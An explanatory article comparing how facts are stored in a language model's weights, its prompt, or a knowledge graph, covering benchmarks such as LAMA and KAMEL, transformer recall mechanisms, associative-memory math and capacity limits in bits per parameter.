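# Storing facts in a language model's weights, its prompt or a knowledge graph

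## What a fact is and three places to keep it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Some of the facts in its answers were stored in the model during training on large amounts of text. Others come from text that a user or another program supplies along with the question. Databases are an older way to store facts, and one kind, the knowledge graph, keeps each fact as an explicit record linking two things, such as a city and the country whose capital it is. Since 2019 researchers have debated whether language models could replace such databases. Some argue that graphs remain better at memorising facts. Testing that claim requires precise definitions of a fact and of memorising one.

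### Triples, graphs and graph stores

The simplest facts relate one thing to another. The usual notation for them is the triple (subject, relation, object), as in (Star Wars, director, George Lucas). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, bases its format for exchanging facts on triples. Its *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines a graph as a set of triples. This is a graph in the mathematical sense of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Subjects and objects are the nodes, and each relation is a labelled edge from subject to object.

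Triples are more useful than a plain list because they share nodes. In an example from W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), one triple records that Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa, and another records that the Mona Lisa was created by Leonardo da Vinci. A query can follow both edges to find people interested in Leonardo's paintings, although no single triple contains that answer. A question that needs two or more linked facts is called a multi-hop question.

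*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines a knowledge graph as a graph of data "intended to accumulate and convey knowledge ...", with nodes for entities and edges for the relations between them. The paper acknowledges that this definition is contentious. The phrase goes back to at least 1972, but its present use began in 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and others followed with their own. Company graphs are mostly internal, but some other graphs are open, including Wikidata, which volunteers build. A graph can be built without designing tables in advance, and if nobody has entered a fact, the graph just lacks that edge.

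A graph store is database software that keeps and indexes triples and answers exact queries over them. W3C treats a graph as a static snapshot, so adding or removing one triple produces a different graph in the same store.

### One film in three stores

Suppose a system has to store three facts: George Lucas directed *Star Wars*, the film came out in 1977, and Lucas also directed *The Phantom Menace*. The table below shows each fact as training text, as a line in a prompt and as a database row. The codes in the last column are Wikidata's and come from *The structure of Wikidata*, a tutorial page for its query service.

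| Triple | Training sentence | Prompt line | Database row |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Star Wars, director, George Lucas) | "Lucas wrote and directed Star Wars." | Star Wars: directed by George Lucas | Q17738, P57, Q38222 |
| (Star Wars, release year, 1977) | "Star Wars opened in May 1977 and became a surprise hit." | Star Wars: released in 1977 | Q17738, P577, 25 May 1977 |
| (The Phantom Menace, director, George Lucas) | "Lucas directed The Phantom Menace himself." | The Phantom Menace: directed by George Lucas | Q165713, P57, Q38222 |

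Training is the route into the model itself. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. What it assigns depends on its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts and of which large models have billions. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps,

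p(w₁, …, w_T) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

and training nudges the parameters so that this product rises for the texts in the training set. After the sentence "Lucas wrote and directed Star Wars", the film's title becomes slightly more probable as a continuation of "Lucas wrote and directed". Each time the fact turns up in training counts as one exposure. No row for it exists anywhere in the model afterwards, only small changes to numbers that also serve a great many other facts. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can answer from its weights alone.

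The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. If the three prompt lines come before the question "Who directed Star Wars?", the model can take the answer from them. Its parameters don't change, and a new conversation starts without the lines unless someone supplies them again. Facts supplied in the prompt are called in-context knowledge. They must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can read at once.

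A query to the graph store gives two parts of a triple and leaves the third open. The query (Q17738, P57, ?) returns Q38222, the code for George Lucas. The reverse query, (?, P57, Q38222), returns both films, and the store's indexes make either lookup fast. The codes also avoid ambiguity, because Q17738 refers only to the film, while "Star Wars" is also the name of a series and several video games. A person or program must separately match the words of a question to the right code, a step known as entity resolution.

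Research surveys use much the same division. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish parametric, contextual and external memory, and add a fourth type for records of events and procedures. They also report that researchers disagree on how to classify an external document that a program fetches and pastes into the prompt. The same question arises for a triple fetched from a graph. The simplest answer is that the triple is then in two places, because it stays in the graph while the model reads a copy in the prompt.

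### What counts as memorising

A store of facts must do more than repeat memorised text. A model might complete "Lucas wrote and directed" with the right title but fail when a user asks who directed *Star Wars*. The correct completion shows encoding, which means that the fact is in the weights and the model can produce it in a context like the one where it learned the fact. Recall is the harder ability to produce an encoded fact when the question takes some other form.

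For comparing stores, memorising facts means returning the right object for a given subject and relation, and doing so for many facts at once, including obscure ones. The store should answer correctly however the question is worded and in either direction, so a store with the *Star Wars* triple should also be able to answer which films Lucas directed. It also has to give the right answer after a fact changes, which is demanding for facts such as release dates. Warner Bros. first scheduled Bong Joon Ho's *Mickey 17* for 29 March 2024, moved it to 31 January 2025 and then to 18 April, and finally released it in the United States on 7 March 2025. News articles giving each of these dates are still in circulation, but only the 7 March date is correct.

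Sometimes a subject and relation have several right objects. In *Statements with Qualifiers*, another page of the Wikidata tutorial, a query for the publication dates of nine *Star Wars* films returns 32 results, because films open on different days in different countries. Wikidata attaches the country to each date as a qualifier, which is extra information that a bare triple has no slot for. Some answers that seem to be errors of memory are correct for a country that the question didn't specify.

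### Scoring an answer and finding its source

The strictest common score is exact match. An answer passes only if it is the same string as the reference answer, usually after punctuation is removed. If the reference is "George Lucas", the answer "It was George Lucas" fails. Good tests also accept alternative names, such as "USA" for "United States of America".

Questions with several right answers need a score that gives partial credit, and the usual one is F1. Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, illustrate its ingredients with the languages that the actor Natalie Portman speaks. The reference list has five: English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. Suppose a model answers English, Spanish, French and Italian. Three of its four answers are right, a precision of 75%. It has found three of the five reference answers, which gives a recall of 60%. (Recall in this formula is only a proportion,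 and has nothing to do with how a question is worded.) F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

Listing every language on Earth would give perfect recall but almost no precision, so F1 would be near zero. When there is one right answer and the model gives one answer, F1 is either 0 or 1 and equals the exact-match score. Many question-answering tests instead compute F1 over the words within an answer. If the right answer is "George Lucas", "Lucas" scores 0.67 on word-level F1 but 0 on exact match. F1 scores from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable.

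These scores don't show where an answer came from. If a model can search the web, a right answer may have come from the search results. A closed-book test removes documents, search and databases, leaving the weights as the only source of facts. Zhang and colleagues recommend running the same questions both closed-book and with retrieval, to separate what the model can do alone from what the extra information adds. Even in a closed-book test, a right answer may be a good guess rather than a stored fact, and this problem recurs throughout the history of the comparison.

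### Language models as knowledge bases

The modern comparison began in 2019, when Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues proposed querying a language model instead of a database (*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*). They wanted to avoid the series of programs needed to fill a knowledge base from text. These programs find names, work out which entity each name refers to and extract the relations, and errors accumulate from one step to the next. A language model learns from raw text, without human labels or a fixed list of relations.

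Their test, LAMA (for LAnguage Model Analysis), turns each triple into a cloze statement, a sentence with one word missing. The triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) becomes "Dante was born in ____". The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words, and the fact counts as known if the right word comes first. LAMA's largest set of Wikidata facts, T-REx, has 34,039 facts across 41 relations. The best model was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, trained largely by filling in blanks in Wikipedia and books. It ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, averaged over the relations.

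The baseline in this test was a knowledge graph that an extraction program built from sentences known to express the test facts. It scored 33.8% with generous help from Petroni and colleagues. Whenever the program found a triple with the right relation in a sentence, they treated its subject and object as the correct ones, even if the program had picked out the wrong names. With simple string matching instead, the graph scored 6.1%.

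So BERT was competitive with a graph extracted automatically from text, not with Wikidata itself. The test facts came from Wikidata, so an exact lookup there would have returned all of them. The result is good evidence that training on text rivalled one way of turning text into a graph, but it is hardly evidence about which store keeps facts better once they are in it.

BERT-large's average score also concealed wide variation between types of relation. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital, but 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects. LAMA tested only objects that were one token long, using one sentence template per relation. Because another wording sometimes worked better, Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo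 Conti, for instance, BERT-large ranked Rome first and the correct answer, Florence, second, with almost the same probability. However, guessing could inflate the scores. A baseline that gave the most frequent objects for each relation, whatever the subject, scored 22.0%.

Kalo and Fichtel designed KAMEL to close these gaps. It has 234 relations with 200 test questions each. Answers can be any length, can be numbers or years, and can include up to ten items. They removed facts whose subject contains the answer, such as (Kenya national rugby league team, sport, rugby league). Every fact occurs in the English Wikipedia, which is part of most training sets. They tested five text-generating models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters closed-book, with up to ten sample questions and answers in the prompt to show the format.

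The best model, OPT-13b, reached an F1 of 52.90% on LAMA and 17.62% on KAMEL. Some of the drop comes from the relations KAMEL adds. On the 40 relations that both tests cover, the model's KAMEL score was 23.99%, still less than half its LAMA score. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to the entities in the questions. LAMA's one-token answers tend to be countries and famous cities, while KAMEL also asks about long-tail facts, which concern entities that people rarely write about, such as villages and minor public figures.

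Models could still score points by guessing. OPT-13b scored 93% on animal breeds, because most of the animals with a breed in Wikidata are racehorses and all of those are Thoroughbreds. Always giving the most frequent answer for each relation scored 9.7% over the whole test. On the two relations in the film example, where the most frequent answer is rarely right, OPT-13b scored 2% for directors and 1% for publication years. OPT-13b is small and old by 2026 standards, so its results don't show what current models recall.

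Neither test compared a model with a working graph store. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the familiar trade-off between the two. External stores are usually easy to inspect and update, but they depend heavily on how well people or programs build and search them. Memory inside the model is more closely integrated with its processing but harder to inspect or edit. It is still unclear for which tasks a graph store is better at memorising facts, and whether any advantage comes from the graph itself or just from keeping facts as explicit records outside the weights.

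## How a transformer stores and reads a fact in its weights

A model that answers "Who directed *Star Wars*?" closed-book has to compute the answer from the question and its weights, because it has no record to look up. Researchers have traced much of this computation in transformers, the network design behind most current language models, though mainly in models that are small by 2026 standards.

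### From the question to the answer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to the vector. For the token at position i and layer l,

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾.

Here h is the token's vector, and the term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The term m comes from a feed-forward layer (called an MLP in many papers), which works on one position at a time. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

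Take the prompt "Star Wars was directed by", which the model should continue with "George". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts of this kind in each of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and found that the computation usually goes through three steps:

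1. The name's tokens come together at its last token, "Wars", the earliest position that can draw on the whole name. Feed-forward layers in the lower part of the stack then add many attributes of the subject to the vector there.
2. Information about the relation, "directed by", reaches the last position.
3. Attention in the upper layers carries the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's position to the last one.

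To see the first step, Geva and colleagues converted vectors from inside the model into vocabulary words, which the model normally does only at the end. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", although the prompt contained none of them. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also occurred in Wikipedia passages about it. When they set the output of ten early feed-forward layers to zero, that share fell by about 88%. Setting attention outputs to zero instead lowered it by less than 30%.

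They tested the other two steps by preventing the last position from attending to certain words. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, and the drop was largest in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before the attribute does. In GPT-2, the final answer was the top-ranked word in the attention output of at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. The same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

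Attention layers also seem to store some facts. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2, at least one attention head (one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer) stored the link between subject and attribute in its weights. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memory

The idea that feed-forward layers hold facts is older than this step-by-step account. These layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading their two weight matrices as keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

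FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ.

The input x is the vector at one position, and each row kᵢ of the matrix K is a key. The dot product x·kᵢ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. The function f sets negative dot products to zero, and the result is the weight given to the value vᵢ, the matching row of V. The layer compares the input with all its keys and returns a weighted sum of values, whereas a database lookup finds the one record with the right key.

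To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. The model has 4,096 keys per layer. For each sampled key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing found at least one repeated pattern in the passages for every sampled key. Keys in lower layers tended to respond to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while keys in upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

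These memory cells don't correspond to single facts, however. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked word in the layer's combined output was not the top-ranked word of any single cell. "Star Wars" would therefore activate hundreds of cells per layer, and the director's name would come from their sum. Researchers still interpret the feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, describes it as a module for retrieving knowledge.

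### Does a fact have a location?

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the first run. The effect of that vector is

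P(answer with noise and one vector restored) − P(answer with noise).

Averaged across 1,000 facts in a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at layer 15 for the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the contribution of feed-forward layers at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the stack retrieve facts while the model processes the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact. They tested this by altering one matrix in one layer to change facts, which worked well.

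Such an edit can succeed at a layer where the original fact was not stored, so its success is weaker evidence of the fact's location than it first seemed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then tried to overwrite each one at several layers. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that editing methods usually target, yet edits succeeded at nearly every layer they tried, whether or not the trace pointed there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. A possible reason is that all layers add to the same running vector, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh the others' contributions.

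Where facts are stored also seems to differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 correctly recalled facts for each. Small GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern of large effects in early feed-forward layers. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had the larger effect. Follow-up tests on Qwen gave mixed results. Cutting those attention layers out of the restored path made little difference, but a blunter test, which set the output of five neighbouring layers to zero, again pointed to attention. Overall, the evidence suggests that facts are spread over several components, in proportions that depend on the architecture.

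### Many facts in one matrix

It may seem odd that one set of numbers can hold many facts at once. The simplest model of how this works is the linear associative memory, which dates from the early 1970s. Meng and colleagues used it to design their edits. Suppose each fact i has a key vector kᵢ, which represents a subject and relation such as "Star Wars, director", and an object vector vᵢ, which represents "George Lucas". All the facts go into one matrix:

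W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ.

The product vᵢkᵢᵀ is a grid of numbers in which the entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of vᵢ times the b-th number of kᵢ. Storing another fact means adding another grid on top of the rest. To read fact j, multiply W by its key:

W kⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·kⱼ) = vⱼ (kⱼ·kⱼ) + Σ_{i≠j} vᵢ (kᵢ·kⱼ).

If every key has length 1, then kⱼ·kⱼ = 1, and the result is

W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} vᵢ (kᵢ·kⱼ).

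The first term is the signal, the object that the query should return. The rest is interference from every other object, weighted by the similarity between that object's key and the key in the query. The model then scores each candidate object by the dot product of its vector with this result.

If all keys are at right angles to each other, the interference is zero. But vectors of d numbers allow at most d such directions. Random vectors of length 1 are a good compromise, because the typical dot product between two of them is only about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. If the object vectors are random too, the score of the right object is

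vⱼ·W kⱼ = 1 + Σ_{i≠j} (vⱼ·vᵢ)(kᵢ·kⱼ).

Each term in the sum is about 1/d in size and has a random sign, so N facts together add noise of about √N/d. This noise stays well below 1 as long as N is well below d², the number of entries in the matrix. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that such a matrix can hold close to d² facts, up to logarithmic factors.

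The proof for the linear case requires every fact to have a different object. If n facts share an object, as thousands of films share a country, their leaks all add to the score of that object. The noise in its score is about √(n/d), which becomes a problem once n approaches d. In the worst case, capacity drops from about d² to about d.

### Why similar facts get confused

Random keys are an optimistic assumption, since a model tends to give similar things similar vectors. Consider a memory with two facts, that George Lucas directed *Star Wars* and that Irvin Kershner directed its sequel, *The Empire Strikes Back*. Let the keys be k₁ = (1, 0) for *Star Wars* and k₂ = (0.96, 0.28) for the sequel. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.96. Let Lucas be (1, 0) and Kershner (0, 1). The matrix is then

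W = [1, 0; 0.96, 0.28],

with a semicolon separating the rows. Asking for the director of *The Empire Strikes Back* gives W k₂ = (0.96, 1), so Kershner wins by only 0.04. Language models turn scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The table shows the result for this query, and for two variations.

| Stored facts | Score for Lucas | Score for Kershner | Probability of Kershner |
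|---|---|---|---|
| Keys at right angles | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Keys with dot product 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 | 51% |
| Same keys, *Star Wars* fact stored 10% more strongly | 1.056 | 1 | 49% |

In the last row, the model gives the wrong answer because training stored a related fact more strongly than the correct one. More people may write about that related fact.

Training can do better than adding facts up. The matrix W = [1, −3.43; 0, 3.57] returns exactly Lucas for k₁ and exactly Kershner for k₂. But its large weights magnify the small difference between the keys, so its output is sensitive to any shift in a key. If another wording of the question moved the *Star Wars* key from (1, 0) to (1, 0.15), Kershner would outscore Lucas, 0.54 to 0.49. A graph store doesn't have this problem once it has the right identifier, because it matches identifiers exactly, even when two differ by only one digit.

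Real models behave roughly as this account predicts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) assumed that a fact's signal grows with its frequency in the training data and that interference shrinks as models get larger. They asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked the references against publication databases. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, an S-shaped curve based on model size and the number of publications on a topic explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms other than interference could produce the same curve.

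### Perfect recall with one layer

Nichani and colleagues also asked how large a complete transformer layer must be to recall every fact in a set. In their artificial task, the model sees a subject token and a relation token mixed in with irrelevant tokens, and must produce the right object. With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts to store.

In a construction by Nichani and colleagues, attention heads filter out everything except the subject and relation and pass the sum of those two vectors to the last position. The feed-forward layer then works as an associative memory that maps this sum to the object. They proved that a single transformer layer can reach 100% accuracy if its feed-forward parameters grow in proportion to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors, and if attention is large enough to filter the input. In a second construction, attention alone stores the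 facts, and its parameters must grow at a similar rate.

They then trained small models on randomly generated facts. The largest set of facts that a model could learn to at least 99% accuracy grew linearly with the model's total number of parameters. More attention parameters could also make up for a smaller feed-forward layer. This makes the differences between the GPT and Qwen families less surprising, since both components can store facts.

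The proofs assume fixed random token vectors, whereas real models also learn these vectors. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained the vectors jointly with the rest of a one-layer model. They found that the vector length needed to memorise N random triples grew only with the logarithm of N, although the table of token vectors still grew with the number of entities.

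### How training writes a fact

Nobody inserts these key-object products by hand. They build up through the small weight changes of training, which an algorithm called gradient descent calculates. For the linear memory, it is possible to write these changes out. If p_o is the probability the model gave to object o, and η is a small step size, one exposure to a fact with key k changes the matrix by

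ΔW = η (v_correct − Σₒ pₒ vₒ) kᵀ.

This update has the same form as a term in the associative memory. It adds some of the correct object under the current key and subtracts a blend of the objects that the model predicted. The change is large when the model gave the correct object a low probability. As that probability approaches 1, the bracket approaches zero and further exposures add almost nothing.

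The result also holds beyond this toy memory. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory over its training examples. In a full transformer, though, each training step changes all the layers, including those that produce the keys, so a fact's key can change after training has stored something under it. Later training on facts with similar keys also changes the same weights.

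Models can also learn what kind of answer fits before they learn the answer itself. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model with many more subjects than relations goes through a stage in training when it uses only the relation. If asked for the capital of France at this stage, it gives the capital of a random country. In one experiment, each relation had eight possible objects, and for a while the model in effect chose among them at random before it learned to use the subject. If training ends before the model gets past this stage for a rare fact, it may give a confident answer of the right type that is no better than a guess.

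### Stored but not extractable

A model can learn a fact perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. Because the people were fictional and the models trained only on this material, the training data could not have included questions about them by accident.

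They first trained a model on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Larger models and up to 1,350 exposures per person didn't solve the problem. With five biographies per person, with varied wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

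To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. In the single-biography model, a classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from the preceding combination of birth date, city, university and major. In the model trained on five varied biographies, classifiers could predict nearly all six attributes as soon as the person's name was complete.

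In associative memory terms, the first model had stored the employer under the wrong key. A question that contains only the name doesn't produce that key, so the model doesn't retrieve the employer. Birth dates support this explanation. They always came straight after the name, so the name made up most of their key, and the single-biography model answered 33% of questions about them correctly.

Shuffling helps because it makes the preceding sentences unreliable as clues. When each sentence had only one wording, using five random orders instead of one raised accuracy from 4.4% to 70%. Mixing questions and answers into the original training also worked. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people for whom it had seen only one biography. Giving some of the invented people many varied biographies, as celebrities have, also improved accuracy for the others.

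These experiments used small models and artificial texts, whereas web pages describe famous people in many ways. The finding matters most for long-tail facts, which may appear in one wording on one page. The model gets only a weak training signal from so few exposures, and it may also store the fact under a key that no ordinary question produces. Training text that gives the subject and object in only one order causes a related failure, known as the reversal curse.

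### Separate associations or a map of the graph

In the associative account, each fact is a separate item, and the vectors for subjects and objects are arbitrary labels. Facts in a knowledge graph share nodes, however, and a model might arrange its vectors to reflect the shape of the whole graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call these two possibilities associative and geometric memory. If Φ(u) is the vector for node u, the simplest versions score a link between u and v as follows:

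- associative: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where the matrix W holds the links
- geometric: Φ(u)·Φ(v), where the positions of the vectors hold the links.

In a geometric memory, nodes a few steps apart in the graph have similar vectors even if they never appeared together in training, so the distance between two vectors carries information that no single training example contained.

To tell the two apart, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on graphs in which many separate paths of equal length branch out from a central node. The training data included every edge as a separate fact, in both directions, and the solutions for 75% of the paths. The test gave the model the far end of one of the remaining paths and asked for the first node after the centre. If the model stored only separate associations, it would have to trace the path back internally, edge by edge. Because training doesn't reward partial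 progress, the time needed to learn this should grow exponentially with the length of the path.

Yet transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, and succeeded on paths of six to ten steps. The vectors for the two ends of a path lay closer to each other than to those for nodes on other paths, so a model could compare vectors instead of doing the long search. This arrangement appeared even when the training data contained only single edges and no path problems. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors so that training could not rearrange them, models failed at a version of the path task.

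It is unclear why training produces the geometric solution rather than the associative one. On tiny graphs, wide models could find an associative solution in two training steps, while the geometric one took about 100. The geometric solution is also not much more compact, since for sparse graphs the associative one needs at most twice as much information. A partial explanation comes from a simpler two-layer network, in which training gradually filters out local detail and leaves only the broadest patterns in the graph (its leading eigenvectors). Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer mixes associative and geometric memory.

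All of this evidence comes from artificial graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the associative account is enough for unrelated facts. If geometric storage also occurs with ordinary text, the weights have an advantage for some multi-hop questions. Transformers given path graphs of this type in the prompt failed to learn the same task even when the graphs were tiny.

The drawback of a geometric memory is that it retrieves links only approximately and can suggest links that don't exist. Lucas wrote the story for *The Empire Strikes Back* and directed other films in the series, so a good geometric memory would place him close to it. That closeness would help the model answer questions about who was involved in the series, but it would also make the model more likely to wrongly name him as the sequel's director.

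## How many facts fit in the weights

A model's weights are a finite list of numbers, so they can represent only a limited number of different sets of facts, however the model arranges them. Better training can't raise this limit. Trained models stay well below it. The best-known measurements put them at between an eighth and a quarter of the maximum for 16-bit weights.

### The counting bound

This kind of limit is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely values takes three bits, because log₂ 8 = 3.

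Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, derive the ceiling by counting. They fix a list of S names and a list of attributes, such as birthplace, and give each attribute a set of possible values, |Vₐ| in number for attribute a. A dataset assigns every name one value for each attribute. The question is how large a model must be if, for every possible dataset, some setting of its weights answers all the questions correctly. The argument has three steps:

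1. A model with P parameters of b bits each has bP bits in total, so its weights have at most 2^(bP) different settings.
2. One name can have ∏ₐ |Vₐ| different combinations of values. With S names, the number of possible datasets is (∏ₐ |Vₐ|)^S.
3. One setting of the weights gives one answer to each question, so two different datasets need two different settings. There must be at least as many settings as datasets: 2^(bP) ≥ (∏ₐ |Vₐ|)^S.

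Taking logarithms and dividing by b gives

P ≥ (S/b) Σₐ log₂|Vₐ|.

Houliston and colleagues tested this with invented people who each have a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). Storing one person's facts therefore takes 2.81 + 14.04 + 7.73 + 6.64 = 31.22 bits. Storing the facts for a million people takes at least 31.2 million bits, or about 1.95 million 16-bit parameters.

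The bound applies to a whole family of possible datasets. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that for one dataset known in advance, a designer could build the answers into the program and need no trainable parameters. The bound also applies outside neural networks, since a file on a disk needs the same 31.2 bits per person if the values are random. But a disk file can grow, whereas a model's designers normally fix P before training starts. Houliston and colleagues also prove that a model that looks up its facts in a database needs no extra parameters as the database grows.

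The trained models needed far more parameters than the minimum. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest one that recalled at least 95% of each dataset. Each extra fact took about 8.14 extra parameters. An average fact in this data carries 7.8 bits, so the models stored roughly 1 bit per parameter.

### Why related facts cost less

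The bound assumes that any value can go with any name. Real facts are more predictable than that, and a predictable fact carries less information. If value v has probability p(v), the average cost of a fact is the entropy

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v),

which reaches log₂|V| only when all values are equally likely. An attribute with 100 values costs at most 6.6 bits. If 90% of subjects have the same value and the others have one of the remaining 99 at random, the cost falls to 1.1 bits. A model can then learn the common value once and spend its capacity on the exceptions.

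Some facts can also be predicted from others. Suppose five members of a family share a birthplace, an address and an occupation but have separate birth dates. Storing these facts for five unrelated people would take 5 × 31.2 = 156 bits. Storing them for the family takes 5 × 14.0 bits for the birth dates plus 17.2 bits for the shared facts, about 87 bits in total. In the proof, this regularity means there are fewer likely datasets to tell apart, so the model needs fewer settings of its weights.

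Houliston and colleagues tested whether trained models achieve this saving. In their data, a person's value for an attribute depended on the family name with probability α and was otherwise random. As α rose, smaller models could recall 95% of the facts. Trained models can therefore achieve the theoretical saving, at least for a regularity as simple as a shared surname.

### Two bits per parameter

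In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li made the most detailed measurement, in a sequel to their experiments with invented biographies. They used up to 20 million people, and they reworded each biography and reordered its sentences every time it appeared. Excluding names, the facts about each person contain 47.6 bits of information. Place of work adds nothing because the employer determines it. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data, which takes about 4 more bits per person when there are 10 million people.

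To count what a model has learned, they subtract its remaining uncertainty from the total. If an attribute has |V| equally likely values and the model gives the right one a probability of q, it has recovered

log₂|V| − log₂(1/q) bits.

An employer is one of 263 companies, so it carries 8.04 bits of information. A model that gives the right company a probability of 50% has recovered 7.04 of those bits. Unlike a right-or-wrong score, this measure counts partial knowledge but not the standard phrases around the facts.

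Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. The best models at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3, whatever their depth or width. Any model with at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of data learned almost all of it. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, but they based that estimate on a word count (about 20.5 billion words), not a count of facts.

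With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, so a single pass through a large web crawl might include a million exposures to the capital of the United States and only one to the founding year of a village school. Long-tail facts are therefore likely to get too few exposures to reach the higher figure, and many get fewer than 100.

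Junk text in the training data further reduces how many such facts a model can store. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. With a special token in front of the useful text, the drop at 100 exposures was only twofold. In ordinary training data, a source label such as a website's domain name could do the same, since it lets the model learn which sources are rich in facts.

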